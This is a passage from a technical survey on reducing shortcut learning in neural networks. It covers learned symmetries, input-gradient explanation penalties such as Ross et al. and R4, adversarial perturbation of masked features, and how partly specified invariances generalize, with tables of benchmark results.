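An exact constraint is only useful if the designer chooses the right symmetry. A handwritten 6 becomes a 9 after a half-turn, so a network with built-in invariance to half-turns must give both the same output. If the two digits are equally common, its accuracy on them cannot exceed 50%, however much data it is trained on.

Mistaking the core feature for the shortcut is worse still. Averaging the two-number model over flips of r instead of s leaves only b·s. This model is still right 84% of the time on familiar data, so the mistake is easy to miss, but its accuracy falls to 16% when s reverses. With ordinary training, it would have been 50%. In Adly's experiment with rotations by the wrong angle, a false symmetry was also worse than none.

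Like augmentation, an architectural constraint can discard useful information even when the labels satisfy it, such as the fact that all the chairs in a dataset stand upright. Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues tested a rotation-equivariant classifier on 40 types of object, and it was right 68% of the time, whether the objects were upright or randomly turned. Relaxing the constraint raised accuracy to 90% on upright objects and 80% on randomly turned ones. Orientation carries no information when objects are randomly turned, so about half of the improvement on upright objects must have another cause. It may be that exact constraints make a network harder to train.

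### Symmetries learned from data

Their method relaxes the symmetry by mixing two kinds of computation in each layer:

layer output = β · (equivariant part) + α · (unconstrained part).

Earlier methods required the designer to decide how α should change during training, or how strongly to penalise it. Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues let the network learn α, and proved that its final size is at most proportional to the distance between the data and a version of the data with the symmetry imposed. If the data are perfectly symmetric, α goes to zero and the layer becomes exactly equivariant. Otherwise, the layer can remain partly unconstrained. A simpler method that added an unconstrained part without controlling α in this way scored 77% on turned objects and 89% on upright ones, so most of the gain came from relaxing the constraint rather than from the control.

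Augerino, which Benton and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns how far a symmetry extends. It averages the network's output over randomly transformed copies and adjusts the range of the transformations during training:

minimise: average loss − λ · (size of the range).

Without the second term, the range shrinks to zero, because the training loss is lowest when the inputs aren't transformed. Rommel and colleagues extended this idea in AugNet, which also learns which transformations to select from a user-supplied list. They tested both methods on two cartoon pictures whose labels depended on the character and on whether it was upright or upside down. Both methods found the correct invariance, which was to rotations of up to 45° either way. This range of angles is not a group, since two turns of 40° add up to 80°, which is outside the range, so the invariance is only approximate.

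On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 86.6% without augmentation, 91.6% with Augerino and 93.2% with AugNet. Flips and crops chosen by hand reached 93.6%, so learning the symmetry is most useful when nobody knows which transformations to choose.

These methods are useful when a designer is unsure whether a symmetry holds, but risky when the aim is to remove a shortcut. In the two-number example, flipping the sign of s is not a symmetry of the training data, because s predicts the label there. A relaxed model could therefore lower its training loss by using s again. Augerino could too, and whether it did would depend on λ.

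### Irrelevant features that are not symmetries

Changes to a few irrelevant features of language do form groups. For example, the order of four options in a multiple-choice question should not affect which one a model picks. An engineer can make the result exactly invariant to their order by averaging the probability of each option over all 24 orders.

Flattery is different. Let T add a compliment to a prompt x, and average the model over the prompt with and without it:

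f̄(x) = ½ · [f(x) + f(Tx)]

f̄(Tx) = ½ · [f(Tx) + f(TTx)]

These are equal only if the model responds to two compliments as it does to none. Four quarter-turns return an image to its starting position, but adding compliments never restores the original prompt. Compliments can also be worded in endless ways, and no fixed rule turns one into another in every sentence. The proof for averaging therefore does not apply, and there is no group from which to build equivariant layers.

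The input can be removed without a group if software rewrites each prompt in neutral terms before it reaches the model. Any two prompts with the same neutral version would then get the same output distribution. But the software would have to recognise flattery in every form and leave relevant content alone, such as an opinion the user wants assessed. The exact guarantee applies only to the rewritten prompt, so any flattery the software misses can still affect the answer.

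## Explanation penalties: training on the network's gradients

An explanation penalty needs only masks over the irrelevant parts of the training examples, not a group of transformations or edited inputs. The name comes from explainable AI, where researchers try to work out which parts of an input a prediction depends on. The penalty trains the network to lower one of their measures of this dependence inside the mask.

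### The input gradient and the loss

The usual measure is the *input gradient*. During training, software already calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It can extend this calculation to find how the output would change if each input number changed slightly. For an image, this gives one number per pixel. If a pixel's gradient is near zero, small changes to that pixel have almost no effect on the output.

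Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed this loss:

Σ −yₙₖ · log ŷₙₖ  +  λ₁ · Σ (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²  +  λ₂ · Σ θᵢ²

Here n counts the examples, k the classes and d the input features, and ŷ is the predicted probability of a class. The first sum is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for a classifier.

The middle term is the explanation penalty. The mask A is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the rest, so multiplying the gradients by it keeps only those of the irrelevant features. The penalty squares these gradients and adds them up. Ross and colleagues took the gradient of the log probabilities because this worked best in practice. The gradient of the probability itself is large mainly near the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another.

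The last term is *weight decay*, a common addition that keeps the weights θ small. Small weights make the function smoother, meaning its output changes more gradually as the input changes. Weight decay matters a great deal here.

Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on the relevant features because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and far from the decision boundary they should often be small. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) supports their choice. It compared networks trained on pictures of clothing with an added square that indicated the label. When the square no longer indicated the label, ordinary training reached 58.3% accuracy and a method that rewards attention to the relevant region reached 58.2%. The gradient penalty reached 89.4%, about the same as a network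 trained without the squares.

λ₁ is hard to choose. Engineers normally tune such settings on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, a model that uses it may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are about the same size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger λ₁ the network did no better than guessing.

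Their best-known test, Decoy-MNIST, added a small grey patch to a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade of the patch revealed the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. When the penalty used masks marking the patches, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network reached on digits without patches.

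Ross and colleagues also tried a version without human masks. After one round of training, software masks the features with the largest gradients, and training starts again. On Decoy-MNIST, one extra round recovered the lost accuracy. This works only if the network relied on the shortcut in the first round, since otherwise the software would mask the digit. They therefore suggest producing several models this way and letting an expert choose between them.

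### Relatives of the method

Researchers were already penalising derivatives in the early 1990s. Simard and colleagues introduced Tangent Prop, which penalises the change in a network's output as a known transformation, such as a rotation, begins to act on the input. A slight rotation alters many pixels at once, and Tangent Prop penalises the slope of the output in the direction of that combined change. It is the counterpart, for very small rotations, of augmenting the data with rotated copies. Ross and colleagues cite a 1992 method by Drucker and Le Cun that penalises the gradient for every input feature. The loss used by Ross and colleagues does much the same when its mask covers every feature.

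Other researchers kept the structure of the loss but replaced the gradient with another measure of importance. CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalization), which Rieger and colleagues published in 2020, estimates how much the masked region as a whole contributes to the prediction and penalizes that contribution.

CDEP's results are hard to interpret. On Friedrich and colleagues' version of Decoy-MNIST, it raised test accuracy by 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 with arbitrary ones, so almost none of the gain depended on where the masks were. The gradient penalty raised accuracy by 19.9 points with correct masks but only 3.3 with arbitrary ones.

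### Why the penalty matches noise in a linear model

In the two-number example, the output is a·r + b·s, so its gradient with respect to s is b for every input. A penalty of strength v on the square of that gradient adds v·b² to the loss. Data augmentation with noise of variance v on s added the same term, so both methods give the same weights. Neither removes the shortcut completely at any strength.

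This equality depends on the model being linear. For a curved function f, a noisy copy of s gives an average squared error of about

(y − f)² + v·(f′)² − v·(y − f)·f″,

where f′ is the slope with respect to s and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The gradient penalty supplies the middle term but not the last one. With larger noise, higher derivatives matter too.

Many deep networks are piecewise linear, with slopes that change abruptly where the pieces meet. Adding noise to an input can move it onto another piece, and the loss then depends on how the network behaves there. The gradient describes only the piece containing the original example.

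### Flat at the examples, steep between them

The main objection to the method is that the output can still change between training examples even if the gradient is zero at every one of them.

Suppose the metal token comes in two designs, coded as s = 1 and s = −1, and always matches the label in training. Let the model's output be tanh(5s), an S-shaped curve that rises steeply around s = 0 and is nearly flat elsewhere. At s = 1, the output is 0.9999 and the slope is 0.0009. Even with a strength of 1,000, the penalty is below 0.001. Swapping one token for the other changes the output from 0.9999 to −0.9999. The model depends entirely on the shortcut and still has almost the lowest possible loss.

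Collecting more examples would not help, because the new ones would also have s = 1 or s = −1. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, prove that if a model meets a condition on its explanations at enough randomly chosen examples, it will approximately meet it, on average, at new examples from the same source. The number needed depends on how flexible the model is. Given enough examples, then, a network can't meet the condition merely by memorising where its gradients must be small. But the guarantee covers only the gradient at familiar kinds of input, where the tanh model meets the condition and still fails as soon as someone swaps the token.

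Heo and colleagues made the objection more general with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its *length scale* sets how far an input has to move before the output can change much. They considered a function of two features, of which x₂ is irrelevant, and required the gradient with respect to x₂ to be zero at every training example. They then derived a lower bound on how much the output changes when x₂ moves by δ:

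change ≥ 2δ · q · (a term that depends on the position of the input).

Here q is the average of 1/(length scale)². Making the bound small requires a small q, and therefore a very smooth function. Smoothing the function along x₂ alone would be harmless, but weight decay smooths a deep network in every direction, so it also makes the network less able to use the core features. The proof relies on several approximations, so the bound is more of a guide than an exact result.

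Heo and colleagues illustrated the same point with an actual network in a toy example. They trained a three-layer network on points in a plane, where only horizontal position mattered, so the ideal boundary between the classes was vertical. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical beside every training point but bent in the gaps between them. Adding strong weight decay straightened it.

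### Perturbing the masked region

Heo and colleagues' alternative is to change the masked features during training and require the prediction to stay correct:

minimise: loss(f(x), y) + α · max over |ε| ≤ κ of loss(f(x + ε·m), y).

The mask m confines the perturbation ε to the irrelevant features, κ limits its size, and α sets the weight of the perturbed example in the loss. Because of the maximum, training uses the most harmful perturbation within the limit. For the tanh model, a κ of 1.5 is enough to move s from 1 to −0.5, where the output has the wrong sign and the loss is large.

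Finding the true maximum is usually impractical, so Heo and colleagues tried three substitutes:

- Random noise, averaged over several samples, is the simplest and resembles ordinary augmentation confined to the mask.
- Adversarial perturbation starts from the training example and takes seven steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss.
- Interval bounds replace each masked feature with a range of values and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output.

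Interval bounds always cover the worst case, which adversarial search can miss. But the calculated range overestimates the true one by more with each layer, so Heo and colleagues recommend interval bounds only for small networks.

They also showed that, after the Gaussian process is trained on perturbed examples, the change in its output is at most proportional to the largest gap, along x₂, between any possible input and the nearest one covered in training. Better perturbations shrink this gap, so the function does not also have to be very smooth.

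Training against the worst perturbation of s has another advantage in the two-number example. That perturbation increases the model's error by κ·|b|, so even a tiny weight on s noticeably raises the loss. With α = 1 and squared error, any κ above about 1.7 makes b exactly zero. Random noise and the gradient penalty add only v·b² to the loss, which is negligible when b is small, so neither ever removes s completely.

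### When the mask covers many features

Perturbation becomes less effective when many features are masked. Heo and colleagues show this for random noise in a linear model. Suppose D masked features all equal y exactly, and a single core feature equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each masked feature, the best weights are

1/(D + K) for each masked feature and K/(D + K) for the core feature.

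With K = 10, the shortcut receives 9% of the total weight when one feature is masked, but the shortcuts together receive 91% when 100 are masked. This happens because the noise in so many features averages out, leaving their shared signal intact.

A gradient penalty of strength 1 would give the same weights here, for the same reason as in the two-number example, so the result doesn't show that the gradient penalty works better with large masks. It also doesn't apply directly to adversarial perturbation, which can push every masked feature in the same harmful direction. For that method, Heo and colleagues argue less formally that the worst perturbation in a deep network becomes harder to find as the number of masked pixels grows, so the network is trained on weaker perturbations than it should be.

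### The comparison

Heo and colleagues made a harder version of Decoy-MNIST for their comparison. The decoy filled half of the image, the digit was in the other half, and the two halves swapped places at random. They also used two collections of real images. One contains plant leaves, about half of them diseased. Earlier networks had relied on the nutrient solution in the background of these images. The other contains skin lesions, and half of the non-cancerous ones have a coloured patch beside them. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

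| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| CDEP | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Gradient penalty and adversarial perturbation | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
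| Gradient penalty and interval bounds | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

On Decoy-MNIST, combining the gradient penalty with adversarial perturbation raised accuracy to 95.8%, though neither method got much above 50% alone. When Heo and colleagues kept both methods but reduced the penalty to almost nothing, accuracy fell to 57.2%. Reducing the perturbation to almost nothing lowered it to 40.1%.

Their explanation comes from measuring the gradients of the trained networks. After training with the penalty alone, the typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit, because the network had become insensitive to nearly everything. Interval bounds left a much larger gradient on the decoy, 6.7, but this was only about 5% of the gradient on the digit. That network was using the digit but had not completely stopped using the decoy. Combining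 the methods reduced both the gradient on the decoy and its size relative to the gradient on the digit to low levels.

On the real images the gains are smaller and less consistent. For plant leaves, adding the gradient penalty to adversarial perturbation lowered the average from 78.5% to 76.7%, although this difference is within the variation between runs. The test of CDEP may have been unfair, because Heo and colleagues trained a small network from scratch, while Rieger and colleagues had used a pretrained one. The gradient penalty's 46.2% on Decoy-MNIST may be too high, because a separate check at six penalty strengths gave between 21.5% and 36.2%.

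The plant test also favours any method that makes the network rely less on the background, because Heo and colleagues tested on the same kind of leaves with the background replaced by a uniform colour. With strong random noise in the background instead, worst-group accuracy was poor for a task with two classes: 22.0% for ordinary training, 34.8% for the gradient penalty and 50.8% for the penalty with adversarial perturbation.

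For skin lesions, the gradient penalty made the network miss many more cancers, which worst-group accuracy does not show. The penalty raised accuracy on non-cancerous lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. A clinic would probably not accept that many more missed cancers in exchange for fewer false alarms. Combining the penalty with adversarial perturbation gave accuracies of 69.6% and 70.4%, respectively.

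The networks did not fully ignore the patch either. Heo and colleagues covered the patches in non-cancerous images with an average colour to make the patches look like background skin. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with adversarial perturbation, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with interval bounds. The drop varied a lot between runs, but a network that ignored the patch should have lost almost no accuracy.

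### Penalising the steepest slope nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, addressed the main objection within the penalty itself. Their method, R4, penalises the largest masked gradient anywhere in a neighbourhood of the training example:

loss(f(x), y) + λ · max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖m · ∇f(x + m·ξ)‖.

For the tanh model, a neighbourhood of radius 1 around s = 1 extends to s = 0, where the slope is 5 instead of 0.0009, so the penalty is no longer negligible. If every masked slope in the neighbourhood is at most L, moving a distance ε within it can change the output by at most Lε. The penalty therefore controls the network's behaviour between examples, at least within the neighbourhood.

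This maximum is also impractical to find exactly, so the three versions of R4 use the same substitutes as before. Rand-R4 samples random perturbations and keeps the worst one, Adv-R4 searches for a bad one step by step, and Cert-R4 uses intervals to calculate an upper bound.

As Ghitu and colleagues describe them, the algorithms don't match the formula, because they measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood rather than how large it gets. In the two-number example, the gradient for s is b everywhere, so the change is always zero, and an algorithm that penalised only the change would have no effect on the shortcut. In a deep network, the two quantities are more closely related, but a small change guarantees a small gradient only if the gradient at the training example is small too.

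The experiments included two more artificial tests. Decoy-DERM puts a coloured patch on images of skin lesions. Decoy-IMDB puts the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive film review in the training data and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. The table again shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy-DERM | Decoy-IMDB | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
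| Ordinary training | 22.4% | 48.4% | 0.1% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 63.0% |
| Gradient penalty and interval bounds | 88.1% | 70.1% | not tested | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 66.5% | 78.2% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 83.0% | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | not tested | 82.3% | 71.5% |

At least one version of R4 beat the older methods on every dataset, but not always the same one. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On plant leaves, for example, Rand-R4's results had a standard deviation of 29 points. The strongest evidence for R4 is Cert-R4's lead on Decoy-MNIST, where its results varied by less than half a point.

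The Decoy-MNIST figures in the two tables are not comparable. Ghitu and colleagues, like Ross and colleagues, used a small patch in a corner of the image, while Heo and colleagues filled half of the image. This is probably the main reason the gradient penalty scored 85.4% in one study and 46.2% in the other, though the networks differed too. Heo and colleagues made the test harder because every method did about equally well on the earlier version. Ghitu and colleagues also left out the combination of gradient penalty and adversarial perturbation, which had scored 95.8% on the harder version, so these results don't show whether R4 would beat it.

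### How much of the credit belongs to weight decay?

Ghitu and colleagues tested how many masks each method needs by removing masks from the training data while keeping the other settings fixed. Less encouragingly, accuracy hardly changed for every method that used weight decay.

They then also varied the weight decay. On Decoy-MNIST, the accuracy of the older methods fell quickly as weight decay moved away from its best value, but did not depend on the share of examples with masks. Adv-R4 showed a weaker form of the same pattern. Changing the weight decay made little difference to Cert-R4, which they had trained on this dataset without weight decay. Its accuracy collapsed only when there were no masks at all. On Decoy-DERM, the masks mattered somewhat more, but weight decay was still one of the most important settings.

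Ghitu and colleagues suggest that weight decay may control reliance on the shortcut in much of the earlier work, which would mean that the masks contributed very little. They suggest at least that the masks achieve little without weight decay. Heo and colleagues' argument had predicted this weaker claim, since a gradient penalty has an effect between examples only if the function is smooth.

The usual comparison with ordinary training doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient penalty. Ghitu and colleagues trained their ordinary network without regularisation, so the rise from 22.4% to 85.4% on Decoy-MNIST reflects the gradient penalty and weight decay together. A fairer baseline would have been an ordinary network with equally well-tuned weight decay and no masks.

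Weight decay carries no information about which features are irrelevant. In the two-number example, it shrinks a and b equally, so the sign of the output never changes and accuracy when s reverses stays at 50%. When weight decay does reduce reliance on a shortcut, it must be because the shortcut happens to require larger weights than the core feature. A designer can't count on that, because the same setting might suppress the core feature instead on a new dataset.

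### When the explanation misleads

Gradients can be misleading as well as incomplete. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that someone can alter an image imperceptibly so that its gradient-based explanation changes drastically while the prediction stays the same. The cause is the curvature of the network's function, which also lets the output change between training examples. Ghitu and colleagues cite this vulnerability as a reason not to train on the gradient at a single point.

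Pukdee and colleagues cite a broader negative result by Bilodeau and colleagues. Without further assumptions about the model or the data, common methods of scoring feature importance can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model would respond to a changed input. An explanation penalty needs its measure of feature importance to predict that response.

Friedrich and colleagues tested whether a network that appears to ignore a decoy by one measure also appears to ignore it by others. They compared input gradients with Grad-CAM and LIME. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer to highlight the broad regions that most support a class. LIME hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. The table shows how strongly each measure highlighted the decoy on Decoy-MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 100.

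| Measure of importance | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 |

The penalty reduced all three scores, but only the gradient score, which it was minimising directly, fell to zero. The drop in the other two scores shows that the penalty did more than hide the decoy from the gradient measure. The network's test accuracy was 98.8%, the same as without decoys, which suggests that the LIME score overstates how much the network still relied on the patch. Because the measures disagree, accuracy on suitable test data is the only way to decide between them.

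On skin lesions, by contrast, the gradient penalty halved the gradient score for the coloured patch, from 33.2 to 16.6, but did not improve test accuracy. A variant that penalised Grad-CAM lowered the Grad-CAM score from 35.2 to 0.9, but its accuracy was 88.4%, the same as with ordinary training. Friedrich and colleagues take the cleaner explanations as a sign that the methods work. A more cautious reading is that the explanations alone can't establish an improvement. The test set may have contained the same shortcuts as the training data, in which case test accuracy could not reveal one either.

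### Replacing masks with a second classifier

Drawing masks is laborious, and one method avoids it by training a second network to find the shortcut. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train one classifier to predict the label and another to predict a known irrelevant attribute, such as the background of a photograph. Each training step computes a Grad-CAM map for each classifier and penalizes similarity between the two maps. This pushes the label classifier to rely on different parts of the image from those that reveal the background. The method treats the gradients inside Grad-CAM as constants, which avoids the computationally heavy second derivatives that a gradient penalty requires.

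A person has to label the attribute in every image but doesn't have to mark where it appears. The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on two tasks from Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog pictures in which breeds are paired with different backgrounds in training and testing. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the network's loss on the group where it does worst.

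| Training method | Waterbirds | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.7% | 84.1% | 54.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.0% | 90.3% | 54.4% |
| eX2L | 87.5% | 88.1% | 66.3% |

eX2L's result on the hard task is impressive, although its accuracy there had a standard deviation of nearly nine points over three runs. Group DRO did better than eX2L on the easy task, and the two were close on Waterbirds.

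Much of the improvement over ordinary training seems to come from how Medina and colleagues chose the training examples. They drew equally from every combination of label and attribute, which removes most of the link between the two. When they used random sampling instead, eX2L's worst-group accuracy fell from 85.7% to 53.4% on the Waterbirds validation data and from 66.4% to 5.4% on Colored MNIST. They did not report results for ordinary training with balanced sampling, so it is unclear how much the maps contribute. The closest comparison is group DRO, which also used balanced sampling.

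Colored MNIST also shows a limit of any method that works by location. A digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so no map or mask can separate them. The chest X-rays pose a similar problem. A classifier trained to identify the hospital might rely only on the metal token, and eX2L would then not discourage the pneumonia classifier from using the other clues. If it instead used the faint traces spread across most of the scan, the penalty would also discourage the pneumonia classifier from using the lungs.

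## What happens when the invariance is only partly specified

Instructions about what to ignore are usually incomplete. An annotator may outline the metal token on some X-rays and not others, or an engineer may write an augmentation for the token without knowing that the two hospitals also position patients differently. An instruction that covers only part of what the model should ignore is a *partial specification*. It can leave four kinds of gap:

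- Some classes never appear in altered form. For example, the healthy scans might show every design of token and the pneumonia scans only one.
- Some examples carry no instruction, such as scans without a mask.
- Some instructions are inaccurate, such as a mask that covers part of a lung.
- Some shortcuts go unnamed, usually because nobody has noticed them.

Label-flipping edits that miss part of the core feature are also partial specifications, and so is a set of too few environments. In each case, the network may or may not generalize from what is specified to what is missing.

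### Classes that never appear transformed

A person who knows that a tilted 3 is still a 3 will also recognise a tilted 7. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested whether networks generalise in this way. They used images of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and removed examples until the largest class had 4,828 images and the smallest had 5. They then altered each image once at random, rotating the character in one version of the dataset, changing the background's brightness in another, and thickening or thinning the strokes in a third. A network could in principle learn from the large classes to ignore these changes, and then ignore them in the small classes too.

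They measured invariance by the average KL divergence between a network's predictions for a test image and for an altered copy. For all three alterations, networks were less invariant on smaller classes. Showing the small classes more often late in training helped, but the pattern remained. It also remained when every class had the same number of original images and the larger classes differed only in having more altered versions of them. The small classes therefore lacked variety in the alterations, which repeating their few examples could not add.

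If engineers know the alteration, they can apply it to every class. On the dataset with varied strokes, this raised class-averaged accuracy from 39.5% to 53.6%. If they don't know it, they can train a second network to imitate the variation in the data. Zhou and colleagues did this without giving the second network class labels, so that it could learn alterations from large classes and apply them to small ones. This raised accuracy to 49.2%.

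The same method raised accuracy on German traffic signs from 64% to 75% but did not improve it on photographs of 8,142 species. On the characters with varied backgrounds, accuracy was 50.0% with this method and 44.2% with the true alteration. The classifier must therefore have learned something from the generated images besides the intended invariance, so these accuracy gains are an imperfect measure of how well the invariance transferred.

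Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested a much smaller gap. They rotated handwritten digits in steps of 45° and trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on all eight orientations of nine digits. For the remaining digit, they left out only the upright images, and they repeated the experiment with each digit as the incomplete one. All three networks did well on new images in familiar orientations, but much worse on the missing orientation. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. Performance improved with smaller steps between angles, and with enough orientations the networks succeeded.

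Their explanation treats a very wide network as *kernel regression*, which predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to each training image. The architecture determines how similar two images are. Take two digits, labelled +1 and −1, in N orientations each, and leave out one image. If the images are evenly spaced around a ring on which the two digits alternate, the error on the missing image is

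error = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all frequencies).

The table of similarities can be split into patterns that vary at different speeds around the ring, and each λ is the strength of one pattern. The fastest pattern, +1, −1, +1, −1, matches the labels, and its strength is λ_N.

The smallest case has four images: a 5 and a 3, each upright and upside down. Let p be the similarity between two images of the same digit and q the similarity between a 5 and a 3. Each image has similarity 1 to itself. The four λs are 1 + p + 2q, 1 − p (twice) and λ_N = 1 + p − 2q. The table shows what happens when the upright 5, with label +1, is missing.

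| Similarity within a digit (p) | Similarity between digits (q) | Error | Prediction for the missing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the upright 5 looks more like the 3s than like the upside-down 5, and the model classifies it as a 3. Training on both orientations of the 3 doesn't prevent this. In the second row, the digits are distinct enough for the prediction to have the right sign. The architecture in the third row is invariant to half-turns, so it treats the two 5s as identical. This makes 1 − p zero and its inverse infinite, and the error vanishes.

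Extrapolation therefore succeeds when the classes are distinct or when the transformations are so closely spaced that a missing image has near neighbours in its own class. In both the theory and the experiments, accuracy improved gradually as the angles became denser, with no sudden jump. Perin and Deny conclude that ordinary networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't built into them. A convolutional network with built-in invariance to shifts handled missing shifts perfectly. Its design did not guarantee the same for missing rotations, though its errors on pairs of rotated digits were small.

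Earlier theorems about ensembles do not contradict this, because they require every transformed copy of every example. A large pretrained network might extrapolate better than these small ones, since its training data include many objects from many angles. But Perin and Deny cite a 2025 study by Ollikka and colleagues in which people recognised objects in unusual poses better than leading deep networks and most vision–language models did.

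### Examples without an instruction

Suppose only half of the training data in the two-number example carries an instruction to ignore s. The table shows accuracy when s reverses.

| Method | All examples covered | Half covered |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing s with a random draw | 84% | 75% |
| Label-flipping edits | 84% | 79% |
| Gradient penalty of strength 10 | 82% | 79% |

Using s still lowers the loss on the uncovered examples, so s keeps some weight. The gradient penalty is the easiest to repair, because every example shares the same two weights. Masking half of the examples halves the penalty, and doubling its strength restores the original result. In simulations in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), shortcuts kept some of their weight when half of the training inputs were unedited, and Alavi recommends editing every input.

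A deep network doesn't have a single weight for each shortcut, so a penalty on one example may have little effect on another. But as Ghitu and colleagues removed masks from Decoy-MNIST, Cert-R4 kept working until no masks remained. The random and adversarial versions of R4 lost more accuracy, and the older gradient penalty and interval bounds deteriorated quickly.

That comparison is unfair to the older methods because those methods depend heavily on weight decay, which the researchers reduced in proportion to the number of masks. Cert-R4, which they trained without weight decay, gives the clearest evidence.

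Decoy-MNIST is also an easy case for sparse masks because the patch is always in one of four corners, so masks on a small share of the examples cover every position. A shortcut that moved around the image would probably need more masks.

Ghitu and colleagues also cite Cert-R4's good results on skin lesions, where fewer than half of the images have masks. But the images without masks have no coloured patch to outline, so the masks already specified the invariance completely.

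### Inaccurate instructions

Ghitu and colleagues then corrupted the masks by shrinking them, enlarging them, shifting them slightly so that they still overlapped the patch, or moving them far from it. Enlarged masks did the most harm because they also penalise the core feature. Shifted and misplaced masks lowered accuracy too, especially on Decoy-DERM, where the masks are large. Shrunken masks had little effect. The researchers advise practitioners to prioritise mask quality over quantity.

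The two-number example shows why covering the core feature is damaging. If the mask covers both r and s, the gradient penalty amounts to weight decay, and accuracy when s reverses stays at 50%. If it covers r instead of s, a penalty of strength 10 lowers accuracy to 18%, compared with 82% for a correct mask. A misplaced mask on an image will often land on an area the network barely uses, which may be why misplaced masks did less harm than enlarged ones.

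The result for shrunken masks is harder to explain. The patch is a single shade of grey, so any part the mask misses still reveals the label. A linear model would move its weight to the uncovered pixels.

Augmentation produces mislabeled examples when an edit changes the core feature but keeps the old label. This risk grows as engineers use generative models to make edits and other models to check them. Alavi measured the effect on a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and a semi-transparent watermark. In some edits, Alavi deliberately replaced the bird with one of the other class and kept the label. When the other edits varied only the background, making 5% of the edits faulty lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

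Errors did much less damage when the edits varied both shortcuts. With 10% of these edits faulty, worst-group accuracy was still 85.9%, and it rose to 96.9% when Alavi removed a loss term that rewards agreement between each image and its edited copy. When an edit is faulty, that term trains the network to give the same answer for two different birds.

Alavi predicted that the network would tolerate 10% faulty edits when the edits varied only the background and 50% when they varied both shortcuts. Both figures were far too high. Correcting for the smaller class, which makes up 21% of the data, lowers them to 3% and 21%. These match the results better, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the first predictions fail.

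### Shortcuts that nobody named

If we add a second shortcut, t = y + noise, to the two-number example, with the same noise variance of 1, ordinary training gives r, s and t a weight of 1/4 each. Now suppose an engineer knows about s but not t.

| Training | Weights on r, s and t | Familiar data | Only s reverses | Only t reverses | Both reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 96% | 72% | 72% | 28% |
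| s suppressed | 1/3, 0, 1/3 | 92% | 92% | 50% | 50% |
| Both suppressed | 1/2, 0, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Suppressing s helps if s reverses, whether or not t also reverses. But if only t reverses, suppressing s lowers accuracy from 72% to 50%, because s still pointed to the right label, and r and s together outweighed t. Without s, r and t cancel out. The rise in t's weight from 1/4 to 1/3 doesn't explain the drop, since r's weight rises by the same amount.

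In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in images. They built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding another object beside each car. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. For example, an alley or a fire hydrant matched a sedan, and a cow matched a truck.

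They then trained networks with group DRO and varied which shortcuts had labels. The table shows accuracy on images where the background, the object or both did not match the car.

| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
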